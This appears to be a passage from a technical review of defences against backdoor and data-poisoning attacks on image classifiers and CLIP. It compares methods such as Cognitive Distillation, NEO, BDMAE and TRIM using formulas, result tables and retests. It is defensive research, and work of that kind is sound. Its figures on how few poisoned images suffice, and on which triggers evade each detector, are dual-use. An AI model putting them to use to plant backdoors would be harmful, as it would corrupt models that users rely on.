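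The share of alarms that are real also depends on $\pi$, the share of incoming pictures that are poisoned:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

The next table applies this to 100,000 images, using a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 14.5%, which are typical of the better CIFAR-10 results.

| Share poisoned | Poisoned pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
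|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 13,050 | 42% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 13,775 | 26% |
| 1% | 950 | 14,355 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 14,486 | 0.7% |

If 1% of the pictures were poisoned, a person reviewing the alarms would look at about 15 clean pictures for every poisoned one. A system that automatically rejected flagged pictures would reject about one clean picture in seven. The attacker decides how many poisoned pictures to send, and one may be enough for some purposes, such as getting past a face-recognition door lock.

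A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms. If 1% of images are poisoned and the detector still catches 95% of them, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1% for half the alarms to be real. If clean mask norms followed a normal distribution, this would need $\gamma$ of about 2.3. The detector might still catch 95% at that threshold on models where nearly all the poisoned masks are much smaller than the clean ones. It probably wouldn't for WaNet on ResNet-18, because it would still flag the clean images with the smallest masks while missing many poisoned images with slightly larger masks.

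On ImageNet, a badly placed threshold can cause false alarms even when mask size separates poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly. For ISSBA on ResNet-18, the test AUROC was 99.99% and the AUPRC 99.82%, but the detector flagged 53.62% of the clean images. A lower threshold would have removed nearly all these false alarms without missing many poisoned images.

The likely reason is that Huang and colleagues set the threshold using clean training pictures. The ImageNet networks had learned those pictures, but they classified only 57% to 66% of new clean pictures correctly. Carter and colleagues found that misclassified pictures need fewer pixels to support their label, so new pictures may tend to have smaller masks than training pictures. A defender could avoid this problem by setting the threshold with clean pictures from outside the training set.

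### Different poisoning rates

Huang and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 with 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 10% of the images poisoned. Even at 1%, most attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time. Cognitive Distillation's AUROC stayed high at every rate, though it dropped slightly for Blend, DFST, Smooth and WaNet above 5%. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and the isolation step of Anti-Backdoor Learning were much more sensitive to the poisoning rate.

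Masks stay small whether the network learned the trigger from 500 pictures or 5,000, which is encouraging because a defender doesn't know the poisoning rate in advance. But at lower rates, a smaller share of flagged images are actually poisoned, so the alarms become less reliable even if the AUROC is stable.

The tests of Cognitive Distillation also leave out the lowest poisoning rates at which attacks work. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found that four of six attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded almost every time with 0.5% of the training set poisoned. They also report that Trojan, which adds a patch, and Dynamic, which changes a few pixels chosen separately for each image, can succeed with 50 or 100 poisoned images. That is 0.1% to 0.2% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, well below the lowest rate in the Cognitive Distillation tests.

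### Filtering a training set

When a defender is cleaning a training set, missing poisoned images does more harm than removing clean ones. Any poisoned images that remain can plant the backdoor again when the defender retrains, whereas a network trained on 85% of the clean images will usually be only slightly less accurate.

If 2,500 of 50,000 training pictures are poisoned and the filter catches 95% of them, 125 remain. This is more than enough for the Trojan and Dynamic attacks in the most extreme cases that Li and colleagues describe. The filter would have to catch more than 98% to leave fewer than 50. With $\gamma = 1$, CD-L reached that rate on the test sets of 17 of the 55 CIFAR-10 models. The poisoned pictures it misses may be less effective than average at planting a backdoor, since they have the largest masks, but the detection scores don't measure this.

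The defender can remove more images to be safer. Removing the 10% with the smallest masks would eliminate every poisoned image for a model like Detector A, but would leave 125 for one like Detector B. Removing more would hardly help with those 125, because they have the largest masks of all.

Filtering also requires training two models. The defender first trains one on the poisoned set, because the search needs a model that has learned the backdoor. They then run the search on every training picture, remove the ones it flags, and train a new model on the rest.

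### Unlearning the backdoor

A defender can also keep the backdoored model and train it to forget the trigger. Anti-Backdoor Learning does this with a small set $D_b$ of pictures that are probably poisoned and a larger set $D_c$ that are probably clean. If $\ell$ is the classification error and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_b}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

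The minus sign means that training makes the network less likely to assign the suspected images their current labels. A poisoned image's current label is the one the attacker chose, so the network loses the link between the trigger and that label. Ordinary training on $D_c$ maintains the network's accuracy on clean images.

Li and colleagues choose the suspects by how quickly the network learns them. Early in training, whenever the error on a picture falls below 0.5, their method pushes it back up. The error on clean pictures tends to stay near 0.5, but the network learns most poisoned ones so fast that their error falls well below it anyway. The method picks the 1% of pictures with the lowest error. Li and colleagues report that these are enough to unlearn the backdoor even when half the training set is poisoned, and suggest that other detectors could choose the suspects instead.

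Huang and colleagues tried this with mask size on CIFAR-10. They put the 2.5% of pictures with the smallest masks in $D_b$ and the 70% with the largest masks in $D_c$, then trained for five more epochs (passes through the data). With 5% of the pictures poisoned, $D_b$ contains 1,250 pictures and $D_c$ contains 35,000. They left out the remaining 13,750 so that pictures with mid-sized masks didn't have to be classified as poisoned or clean.

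Mask size is better suited to this use than to run-time checking. The defender needs only a ranking, so there is no threshold to set. The defender also doesn't have to find every poisoned image, since half of them would fill $D_b$.

Choosing the images with CD-L left the lowest average attack success rate after unlearning across the five networks and 11 attacks, and CD-F left the second lowest. CD-L also put the most poisoned images in $D_b$ and the fewest in $D_c$.

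Unlearning may still have failed on some of the models included in the average. The method depends on the images with the smallest masks being poisoned, and AUPRC is more informative about this than AUROC. With Detector A, all 1,250 suspects would be clean, so the network would unlearn correct labels and keep the backdoor. For BadNets on PreActResNet-101, where the AUPRC was 12.78%, most of the suspects were probably clean too. A defender can reduce this risk by checking some of the suspects before unlearning, at least if the trigger is visible.

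## Can the search work with only predicted labels and no clean images?

The search can work with only predicted labels and no clean images when the trigger is a small patch, although the defence then mislabels some clean pictures. NEO uses only the model's labels but needs a set of clean pictures, and Cognitive Distillation needs the model's gradients. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes BDMAE, which needs neither clean pictures nor gradients. The defender receives one picture at a time, gets back only its label, and doesn't know whether the picture or even the model is poisoned. BDMAE repairs every picture instead of flagging suspicious ones, and the classifier's label for the repaired version is the final answer.

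In place of clean pictures, BDMAE uses a masked autoencoder, a neural network trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. The autoencoder divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into a 14-by-14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. Even when 75% of the patches are missing, it can usually restore enough to show what the picture contains. Sun and colleagues use public autoencoders in two sizes, Base and Large, both trained on ImageNet. The defence therefore still depends on other people's clean pictures, but it needs none from the defender's own task.

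### Scoring each patch

BDMAE removes a random 75% of the patches, lets the autoencoder fill them in, and asks the classifier for a label. It does this 25 times, in five groups of five. Let $r$ be 1 for patches that are removed and 0 for patches that are kept (the reverse of the masks above), and let $\bar{x}$ be the autoencoder's output. With $r$ enlarged to the size of the picture, the restored picture is

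$$\tilde{x} = x \odot (1-r) + \bar{x} \odot r.$$

BDMAE then gives each patch two scores. The image score measures how much the restoration differs from the original. For each group $o$, BDMAE merges the restored patches into one picture $\tilde{x}_o$ that contains nothing from the original, and compares it with $x$ using the structural similarity index (SSIM). For two small windows $a$ and $b$, this is

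$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is a window's mean, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Identical windows score 1. The image score, after shrinking the similarity map to 14 by 14, is

$$S^{(i)} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{o=1}^{5}\big(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(x,\tilde{x}_o)\big).$$

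It should be high at a trigger, because a trigger is unrelated to the rest of the picture and the autoencoder can't predict it from the surroundings.

The label score is the share of the 25 restorations in which the patch was missing and the label changed:

$$S^{(l)} = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{j=1}^{25} r_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(\tilde{x}_j) \neq f(x)\big].$$

The two scores suit triggers of different sizes. If a trigger spans $k$ patches and all of them must be removed to change the label, a random removal succeeds with probability of about $0.75^k$, which is 32% for four patches but only 1% for sixteen. The label score is therefore weak for large triggers. The image score is weak for tiny ones, because a single pixel barely affects the similarity. When the trigger was one coloured pixel on CIFAR-10 images, the image score alone left an ASR of 20.0%, while the label score alone left 0.5%.

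### One picture through the search

Suppose a photograph of a church contains a small icon that fits inside one patch, and the classifier recognises the church whenever the icon is gone. The icon's patch is missing from about 75% of the restorations, and the label changes in all of them, so the patch's label score is about 0.75. But any other patch is also missing from most of those restorations, so it scores about 0.56. With only 25 restorations, roughly one other patch will match the icon patch's score by chance.

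BDMAE therefore refines both maps. For the label score, it refines only the $L$ highest-scoring patches, where $L$ is the sum of all the scores, here about 110. In each of ten rounds, it removes half of these patches, choosing them partly at random but favouring those with high scores and those next to patches already picked. It then restores the picture and checks the predicted label. If the label changes, the removed patches gain 0.05 and the other half lose 0.05. If the label stays the same, the removed patches lose 0.05 and the other half gain 0.05.

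The icon's patch gains 0.05 each round, whether or not BDMAE removes it. Removing it changes the label, so the removed half gains, while leaving it in place keeps the label the same, so the remaining half gains. After ten rounds its score has risen from 0.75 to 1.25, while most trigger-free patches have gained about as often as they have lost. BDMAE applies the same procedure to the image score, but only for patches that score at least 0.2.

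Finally, BDMAE averages the two maps. If the icon's patch has a refined image score of 1.2 and an ordinary patch has 0.1, the averages are about 1.2 and 0.3. BDMAE restores the patches above each of five thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, then merges the results. In this example, it replaces the icon and leaves most of the church unchanged. If more than a quarter of the patches exceed the lowest threshold, BDMAE raises all five thresholds.

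BDMAE takes 47 label queries and about 50 autoencoder runs per picture, compared with 400 label queries for NEO's initial search. It has no equivalent of NEO's confirmation step. It replaces whatever the label seems to depend on, which in a clean picture may be the object itself.

### Results on patch triggers

Sun and colleagues tested BDMAE on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, faces of 170 people from VGGFace2, and three subsets of ImageNet. The triggers were white or coloured squares one to three pixels wide and, on the larger images, 15-by-15-pixel icons. Without a defence, the ASR averaged between 89% and 100%. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, averaged over the triggers.

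| Data | Clean, no defence | Clean, Base | Clean, Large | Poisoned, Base | Poisoned, Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 92.5% | 92.7% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| GTSRB | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| VGGFace2 | 95.5% | 91.3% | 92.9% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5% | 79.9% | 83.9% | 81.1% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0% | 61.7% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 76.1% |
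| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3% | 59.0% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 73.9% |

With the Large autoencoder, the attack success rate fell to 2.2% on faces and 3.9% on the ten-class ImageNet subset. On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, it fell to 0.7%.

The repair works very well on small pictures, but on the 100-class ImageNet subset it lowers clean accuracy by 13 to 23 percentage points. Accuracy there is lower on clean pictures than on poisoned ones, probably because a poisoned picture contains a real trigger for the search to find. Accuracy falls just as much for a model with no backdoor, from 82.7% to 59.3% with the Base autoencoder. Sun and colleagues describe the effect on clean models as minimal, which is true of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but not of ImageNet. Part of the loss comes from the image score, since using the label score alone kept clean accuracy at about 73% with the Large autoencoder.

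Irregular triggers were harder for BDMAE, such as those from an attack that draws different coloured curves on every picture. With the Base autoencoder, BDMAE cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 98.4% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.7% to 21.4% on GTSRB. In one picture of a dog, it removed a red curve but left a blue one, and the classifier still classified the picture correctly.

Sun and colleagues also tried PatchCleanser, a label-only search designed for adversarial patches, which covers the picture with two masks in turn. If the first mask hides the patch, moving the second should not change the label. On backdoored CIFAR-10 models, the ASR was still 55.0% with this defense. Covering parts of a picture often produced labels that were neither the true one nor the attacker's. These labels disrupted the consistency check, so PatchCleanser defaulted to the majority label, which was usually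 the attacker's. A modified version reduced the ASR to 1.9% but also lowered clean accuracy to 57.6%.

### Full-image triggers

Sun and colleagues designed BDMAE for local triggers and list full-image ones as a limitation. Even their "Blended" attack uses a local trigger, a faint patch of 15 by 15 pixels in one corner. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested BDMAE on full-image triggers as a baseline for their own defence. The table gives the ASR that remained. Imagenette is another ten-class subset of ImageNet.

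| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Faint noise over the whole picture | 30.5% | 17.7% | 57.0% |
| Faint cartoon over the whole picture | 97.0% | 98.2% | 0.7% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 57.3% | 14.6% | 98.4% |

Even the 0.7% for the cartoon on Imagenette is not a success. BDMAE stopped the attack but did not recover what the pictures showed, and the classifier correctly labeled only 42.7% of them after the repair.

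A patch search fails here because the uncovered parts of the trigger still work, as they do when only a few stripes of a striped trigger are covered. If the quarter of the picture left visible is enough to force the attacker's label, the label never changes and every label score is zero. The image score doesn't help much with a warp, since each patch still looks natural. In tests by Yu and colleagues, BDMAE's output for warped pictures had an SSIM of 0.99 with its input, so it had found almost nothing to restore. BDMAE also avoids replacing more than a quarter of the patches, so it couldn't repair a highly redundant trigger even if it found one.

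The same weakness appeared with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Yu and colleagues attacked it with BadCLIP, whose trigger is an invisible change to the pixels. BDMAE cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 35.6% on one dataset and from 99.3% to 49.3% on another.

Sun and colleagues suggest transforming the whole picture before searching it. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) does something similar but searches frequencies instead of locations. It shrinks the picture and enlarges it again with a super-resolution network, which adds plausible detail. If the label changes, it accepts the new one. If not, it splits the picture into frequency bands, from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail, and removes one band at a time. Among the versions that change the label, it keeps the one missing the highest-frequency band. If no version changes the label, it treats the picture as clean.

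This works much better against full-image triggers. In the version with the lowest average ASR on CIFAR-10, 5.2% of warped pictures and 2.3% of blended ones still received the attacker's label. But the ASR for a patch on GTSRB was 54.4%. Accepting any label change also reduces accuracy on clean pictures. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, the average fell from 93.7% to 73.4%.

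### What to put in the gap

A search that uses only predicted labels can't directly distinguish a label change caused by removing the trigger from one caused by the filler. NEO's flat blocker can change the label by creating edges and shapes that weren't in the image. The effects of Cognitive Distillation's random colours tend to average out over its 100 steps, but a single query that returns one label allows much less averaging.

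BDMAE makes the filler look like the missing part of the picture. With the same settings, switching its autoencoder from Base to Large raised clean accuracy on the 100-class subset from 59.0% to 69.5%, which suggests how much realistic filler matters. Some of that gain may come from better scores, since the autoencoder also helps produce them.

A network that generates realistic filler may get important details wrong, such as the shape of someone's eyes. Sun and colleagues found that DiffPure, a defence that regenerates the whole picture, sometimes changed people's facial features. A generative network may also redraw the trigger. In Miah and Bi's CIFAR-10 tests, a trigger patch of 6 by 6 pixels still had an ASR of 100% and 98.8% against two defences that blur or add noise to a picture and then restore it. Miah and Bi suspect that the restoration brought the trigger back. BDMAE is less exposed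 to this risk because its autoencoder doesn't receive the patches it replaces, though a fragment of the trigger in a neighbouring patch could still help it redraw the rest.

TRIM, by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, fills in one segment of the picture at a time. For small pictures it spreads the colours of neighbouring pixels into the gap, and for large ones it uses the image generator Stable Diffusion. It skips any segment larger than a quarter of the picture, since that is probably the main object. On CIFAR-10 it cut the average ASR over five attacks from 97.9% to 3.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. On a ten-class ImageNet subset, the ASR fell to 5.1% and clean accuracy fell from 81.6% to 76.8%.

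Those results include an attack called Blended, but the triggers in that comparison measure 3 by 3 pixels, so the results don't show that TRIM can handle a full-image overlay. TRIM did worst on triggers that vary with the picture, leaving an ASR of 16.3%. Like NEO, it can miss redundant triggers, although it did well against the pair of triggers that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried, with an ASR of 3.5%.

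Better filler can be very slow to produce. Spreading neighbouring colours takes about 0.02 seconds per segment, while Stable Diffusion takes 5.87 seconds. At that rate, a large picture with about 52 segments to test would take five minutes, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy elsewhere give a total of about 7 seconds per picture for the same step and don't reconcile the two figures. TRIM saves time by storing its verdicts on segments and reusing them for similar ones. After 1,000 large pictures, only 28% of segments still needed filling. However, a wrong verdict can carry over to later pictures, as can a wrong position stored by NEO.

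### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and relates each patch to all the others through attention. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) found that some triggers are easier to locate in these networks than in convolutional ones. They computed a heatmap from the transformer's attention and gradients, then covered the image with a black square where the heatmap was brightest. The square was 30 by 30 pixels, the same size as the trigger patches on the ImageNet photographs.

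| Network | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base (transformer) | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 83.9% | 31.0% | 85.3% | 74.2% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |

On ViT-Base, the overlap between the square and the trigger, divided by the total area the two covered, averaged 0.47. For two squares of equal size, that ratio corresponds to hiding about 64% of the trigger. On ResNet-50 the average was 0.04, so the square usually missed the trigger. Two other heatmap methods did no better than Grad-CAM on a smaller convolutional network.

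This defence needs access to the model's internals and doesn't search, since it covers the heatmap's brightest spot in every picture without checking whether the label changes. It does show that heatmaps can be more useful on transformers than on convolutional networks. Its crude filler lowered CaiT's clean accuracy by 11 points, even though the covered square takes up less than 2% of a standard 224-by-224 picture.

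Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, need only labels. They make $T$ altered copies of a picture by dropping random patches, and another $T$ by shuffling the patches, and count how often each changes the label:

$$F_d(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[f(\mathrm{drop}_t(x)) \neq f(x)\big], \qquad F_s(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[f(\mathrm{shuffle}_t(x)) \neq f(x)\big].$$

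They flag a picture if $F_d$ is unusually high or $F_s$ is unusually low. A transformer can usually recognise an object with some patches missing, but a patch trigger stops working when its patch is removed. If each of 20 copies loses 6 of its 64 patches and the trigger sits in one patch, there is an 86% chance that at least one copy loses the trigger. Shuffling scrambles the object, but a full-image trigger survives in the pieces, so the attacker's label is unusually stable.

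On a standard vision transformer, the method caught 90% to 96% of images with a patch trigger and 84% to 91% of images with a simulated reflection. It made few false alarms for patch triggers on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but flagged 35% of clean images on TinyImageNet, which has more classes. It doesn't locate the trigger or repair the label. Redundant triggers also defeat it. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) reports that a newer attack that uses several patches kept an attack success rate of 93% or higher when patches were dropped.

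Doan and colleagues set their thresholds with up to 1,000 clean pictures. When they cleaned a training set without using any known clean pictures, they chose the strictest possible thresholds, flagging a picture if even one dropped copy changed the label or even one shuffled copy kept it. In a test with a patch trigger, retraining the transformer on what was left of CIFAR-10 brought the ASR to 10.0%, which is chance level for ten classes, and left clean accuracy unchanged at 98.9%. Such strict thresholds would be less practical at run time, because every false alarm rejects a picture that someone wants classified.

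### Similar methods that don't search the suspect picture

Two methods resemble single-image searches but solve different problems. SmoothInv (Sun and Kolter, *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*) starts from one clean picture and uses gradients to find a small change that pushes it into a chosen class. It averages the model's predictions over 40 noisy copies, which makes the gradients reveal the trigger instead of an adversarial pattern. The changes it found activated the backdoor in 88% to 99.5% of other pictures, so SmoothInv is closer to Neural Cleanse than to NEO. Mask-aware scaled prediction consistency (MSPC; Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*) looks for poisoned pictures in a training set by multiplying each picture's pixel values and checking whether its label stays the same. It first applies a mask meant to isolate the trigger,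 which Pal and colleagues liken to Cognitive Distillation's minimal pattern. But they fit a single mask to the whole training set, so it can't adapt to a trigger whose position varies between pictures.

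## How do the methods fare when tested again by later studies?

Both methods mostly did worse in later tests than in the original ones. NEO caught about 30% of poisoned pictures in its main retest, compared with the 76% to 100% that Udeshi and colleagues reported. Cognitive Distillation still did well on CIFAR-10, but in one study it missed half the poisoned traffic signs, and in another it sometimes gave poisoned pictures larger masks than clean ones. How the later studies set up the methods probably explains part of the difference.

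### NEO in TrojanZoo

In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared NEO with STRIP on eight attacks. For each attack, they built ten backdoored models and tested each on 100 clean pictures and 100 matching pictures with an opaque trigger. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and triggers of 3 by 3 pixels.

They report the TPR with the FPR fixed at 5%, but the precision figures in their appendix imply other values. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned pictures,

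$$\text{FPR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

The table uses this formula for NEO's FPR.

| Attack | How it plants the backdoor | NEO, TPR | NEO, implied FPR | STRIP, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Uses a fixed trigger | 29% | below 1% | 7% |
| TrojanNN | Picks trigger colours that excite chosen neurons | 23% | below 1% | 13% |
| RB | Uses the reflection of another picture as the trigger | 29% | below 1% | 34% |
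| TB | Moves the trigger around during training | 36% | about 65% | 27% |
| LB | Ties the trigger to deep features so that it survives retraining | 29% | below 1% | 91% |
| ESB | Adds a separate module that recognises the trigger | 64% | 2–3% | 10% |
| ABE | Makes poisoned and clean pictures look alike in the deep features | 28% | about 3% | 7% |
| IMC | Optimises the trigger and the model together | 29% | below 1% | 99% |

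NEO did worst on TB, where it flagged clean pictures more often than poisoned ones, even though its 36% there is its second-best figure in the table. On most of the other attacks it made almost no false alarms, while STRIP's implied FPR was about 10% throughout, so the table understates NEO's performance relative to STRIP's on those attacks. According to TrojanZoo's documentation, users can control STRIP's false alarms by setting a target FPR, while NEO has only a fixed threshold of 0.8.

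Pang and colleagues attribute NEO's high score on ESB to the attack's extra module, which overrides the model's prediction only when it recognises the trigger precisely. Covering even a small part of the trigger should then restore the original label. But this explains only the first half of NEO's procedure. NEO also pastes the covered pixels onto other pictures, and a fragment of the trigger shouldn't activate a module that requires a precise match.

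NEO caught more poisoned pictures when the triggers were larger, at 6 by 6 pixels, whether they were opaque or 80% transparent. Pang and colleagues attribute this to NEO's search, which depends on trigger size because it looks for a position where covering the picture changes the label. STRIP depended less on size and did somewhat worse on the larger triggers.

They don't discuss how trigger transparency affected NEO, but transparency weakened several of the attacks. With an 80% transparent 3-by-3 trigger on CIFAR-10, BadNets succeeded 72.4% of the time, while TB (11.5%) and ESB (10.3%) were close to the 10% expected from guessing. The TPR counts every picture with a trigger, including those where the trigger had no effect, which partly explains a low TPR at this transparency.

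NEO took 7.7 seconds per picture on a workstation graphics card, and STRIP took 0.18 seconds. Pang and colleagues call the overhead of such run-time defences negligible, but NEO's delay would hardly be negligible for pictures from a car's camera.

### Why NEO's detection rate fell

Udeshi and colleagues tested NEO on BadNets and TrojanNN too, so a new kind of attack can't explain the drop. Weak triggers can't explain it either, since all eight attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time in TrojanZoo's undefended baseline. Both studies also define the TPR the same way, so the drop doesn't come from a change in definition.

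A more likely cause is that TrojanZoo's version searches less, placing the blocker 100 times instead of 400. The original NEO also saves a trigger's position, but TrojanZoo's documentation describes no such step, so its version apparently starts again with each picture.

We can estimate roughly how much this could matter by assuming that the blocker is the same size as the trigger, as the documentation suggests, and that NEO succeeds whenever the blocker covers at least two thirds of the trigger. For a 32 by 32 pixel image, the chance of at least one success is then as follows.

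| Trigger | 100 tries | 400 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3, in the extreme corner | 28% | 74% |
| 3 by 3, well inside the picture | 43% | 89% |
| 6 by 6, in the extreme corner | 56% | 96% |
| 6 by 6, well inside the picture | 83% | 99.9% |

The 28% calculated for a small corner trigger nearly matches NEO's score on five of the eight attacks. Those attacks work in very different ways, so the shared score suggests that the search is limiting the results, rather than how the models respond. The calculation also gives better results for larger triggers, as Pang and colleagues found. The match could be a coincidence, because the two-thirds rule is an assumption and the triggers may not have been in the corner.

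The threshold may have contributed. Udeshi and colleagues set it separately for each kind of picture and used 0.475 for faces, where 0.8 might have rejected real triggers. TrojanZoo's version had a false positive rate below 1% on five attacks, so its threshold could have been lower. CIFAR-10 photographs are also harder to repair with a flat colour than handwritten digits, but this affects the repaired label more than detection.

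STRIP's results suggest that TrojanZoo's models or settings made detection harder in general. STRIP caught only 7% of BadNets images in TrojanZoo, but 100% in a later study with a similar FPR, the same architecture and a different small patch on CIFAR-10. One difference is that Pang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data for BadNets, while the later study poisoned 10%. Pang and colleagues did not rerun NEO with its original settings, so all of these explanations remain conjectures.

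*SecurityNet* (2023) describes another use of NEO, together with STRIP and Neural Cleanse, to look for backdoors in publicly available pre-trained models. Without known triggers in those models, such a test can reveal suspicious models or false alarms but can't measure how many poisoned pictures NEO misses.

### Cognitive Distillation in PSBD

*PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the later study in which STRIP did so well, also tested Cognitive Distillation. It introduced a detector that randomly switches off parts of the network and flags pictures whose predictions hardly lose confidence, and compared it with CD-L on three datasets, using ResNet-18 throughout. One dataset was Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and pictures of 64 by 64 pixels.

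Poisoned images made up 10% of each training set, except for Adaptive-Blend, where they made up 1% or 2%. The table gives CD-L's true positive rate (TPR) on the training images, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 91.1% | 46.2% |
| Blend | 97.6% | 46.2% | 87.4% |
| TrojanNN | 99.9% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Label-Consistent | 96.2% | 41.6% | 93.1% |
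| WaNet | 86.3% | 3.1% | 57.7% |
| ISSBA | 96.5% | 70.5% | 97.8% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 43.2% | 2.8% | 33.1% |
| Average TPR | 88.5% | 50.3% | 73.4% |
| Average FPR | 15.7% | 18.5% | 16.7% |

Li and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 average of 85.5%, but their seven results average 88.5%. PSBD averaged 99.4%, 95.5% and 92.9% on the three datasets, with a false positive rate between 12% and 19%.

The CIFAR-10 results mostly agree with the original evaluation by Huang and colleagues. On the other two datasets, the retest found problems that their evaluation was unlikely to reveal. They had trained most of their models on CIFAR-10, and the only attack they tested on GTSRB was BadNets, which CD-L also detected well in the retest. Their average AUROC of about 95% is therefore little evidence of how well the method works on blended or warped traffic signs.

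WaNet and Adaptive-Blend were the hardest attacks overall. In both, the attacker adds training pictures that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. For every poisoned picture, Li and colleagues used two of these with WaNet and one with Adaptive-Blend. Such pictures may train the network to give the attacker's label only when more of the trigger is present, which would make the minimal pattern larger. That would fit the idea that masks are normally small because a network stops learning once part of the trigger is enough.

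On GTSRB, this seems to have reversed the signal. CD-L flagged 3.1% of the warped pictures but 18.2% of the clean ones, so clean pictures were more likely to have the smallest masks. A different threshold wouldn't solve this, because a looser one would flag many clean pictures before it flagged most of the poisoned ones.

The extra pictures can't explain the low scores for Blend on GTSRB or BadNets on Tiny ImageNet. The choice of network probably isn't the cause either, since ResNet-18 gave CD-L its best results in the original evaluation. The penalty weight $\alpha$ is a more plausible cause. Li and colleagues used the original code and the original paper's settings, but that paper lists no settings for Tiny ImageNet. A full mask on Tiny ImageNet has 4,096 pixels, so it would add about 41 to the loss at the CIFAR-10 weight and about 4 at the ImageNet weight. Another possibility for GTSRB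 is that a few strokes or digits are enough to classify a clean traffic sign, in which case its mask would also be small.

PSBD had an advantage in tuning. It chooses its main setting, the share of the network to switch off, for each model by comparing the training pictures with a set of clean ones, while CD-L kept a fixed $\alpha$. The comparison is fair for the two methods as published, but it doesn't show how well mask size would work if $\alpha$ were chosen in a similar way.

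Li and colleagues also report that the older detectors, as a group, performed much worse when only 5% of the images were poisoned, especially on Tiny ImageNet. In the original CIFAR-10 tests, Cognitive Distillation's AUROC had stayed high at poisoning rates between 1% and 10%.

### Cognitive Distillation on pictures with captions

CLIP learns from pictures with captions instead of pictures with class labels. An image encoder converts each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. Training makes the representations of matching pairs more similar. To classify a picture, a user compares its representation with those of captions such as "a photo of a banana".

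Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tested detectors on poisoned versions of CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. Cognitive Distillation and Anti-Backdoor Learning both did poorly. The study's five authors are the four who wrote the Cognitive Distillation paper and Yige Li, first author of the Anti-Backdoor Learning paper, so unfamiliarity with the methods is unlikely to explain the weak results. However, the researchers did have a new approach to promote.

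Unlike in the earlier tests, Cognitive Distillation has no class scores to match here, because the image encoder produces a representation. The attacks also need far fewer poisoned pictures than in those tests. Poisoning 0.01% of the 2.3 million CC3M pairs that the researchers could still download, or about 230 pairs, was enough for a patch trigger to succeed every time on a ResNet-50 encoder.

The next table compares Cognitive Distillation (CD) with DAO, an outlier detector. It gives the AUROC for two image encoders, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16, and the attack success rate on the transformer.

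| Trigger | Share poisoned | CD, ResNet-50 | DAO, ResNet-50 | CD, ViT | DAO, ViT | ASR, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% (ViT: 0.1%) | 97.17% | 99.86% | 8.40% | 95.27% | 99.8% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 0.07% | 48.68% | 97.06% | 50.30% | 70.82% | 19.0% |
| Nashville filter | 0.1% | 98.33% | 99.62% | 95.36% | 96.83% | 41.4% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 99.19% | 99.85% | 45.69% | 95.59% | 12.2% |
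| Blend | 0.1% | 99.64% | 99.88% | 96.36% | 84.50% | 95.8% |
| SIG | 0.1% | 99.06% | 99.69% | 80.05% | 96.06% | 82.9% |
| Three triggers, several target labels | 0.1% | 95.33% | 98.76% | 51.70% | 86.81% | 36.2% |

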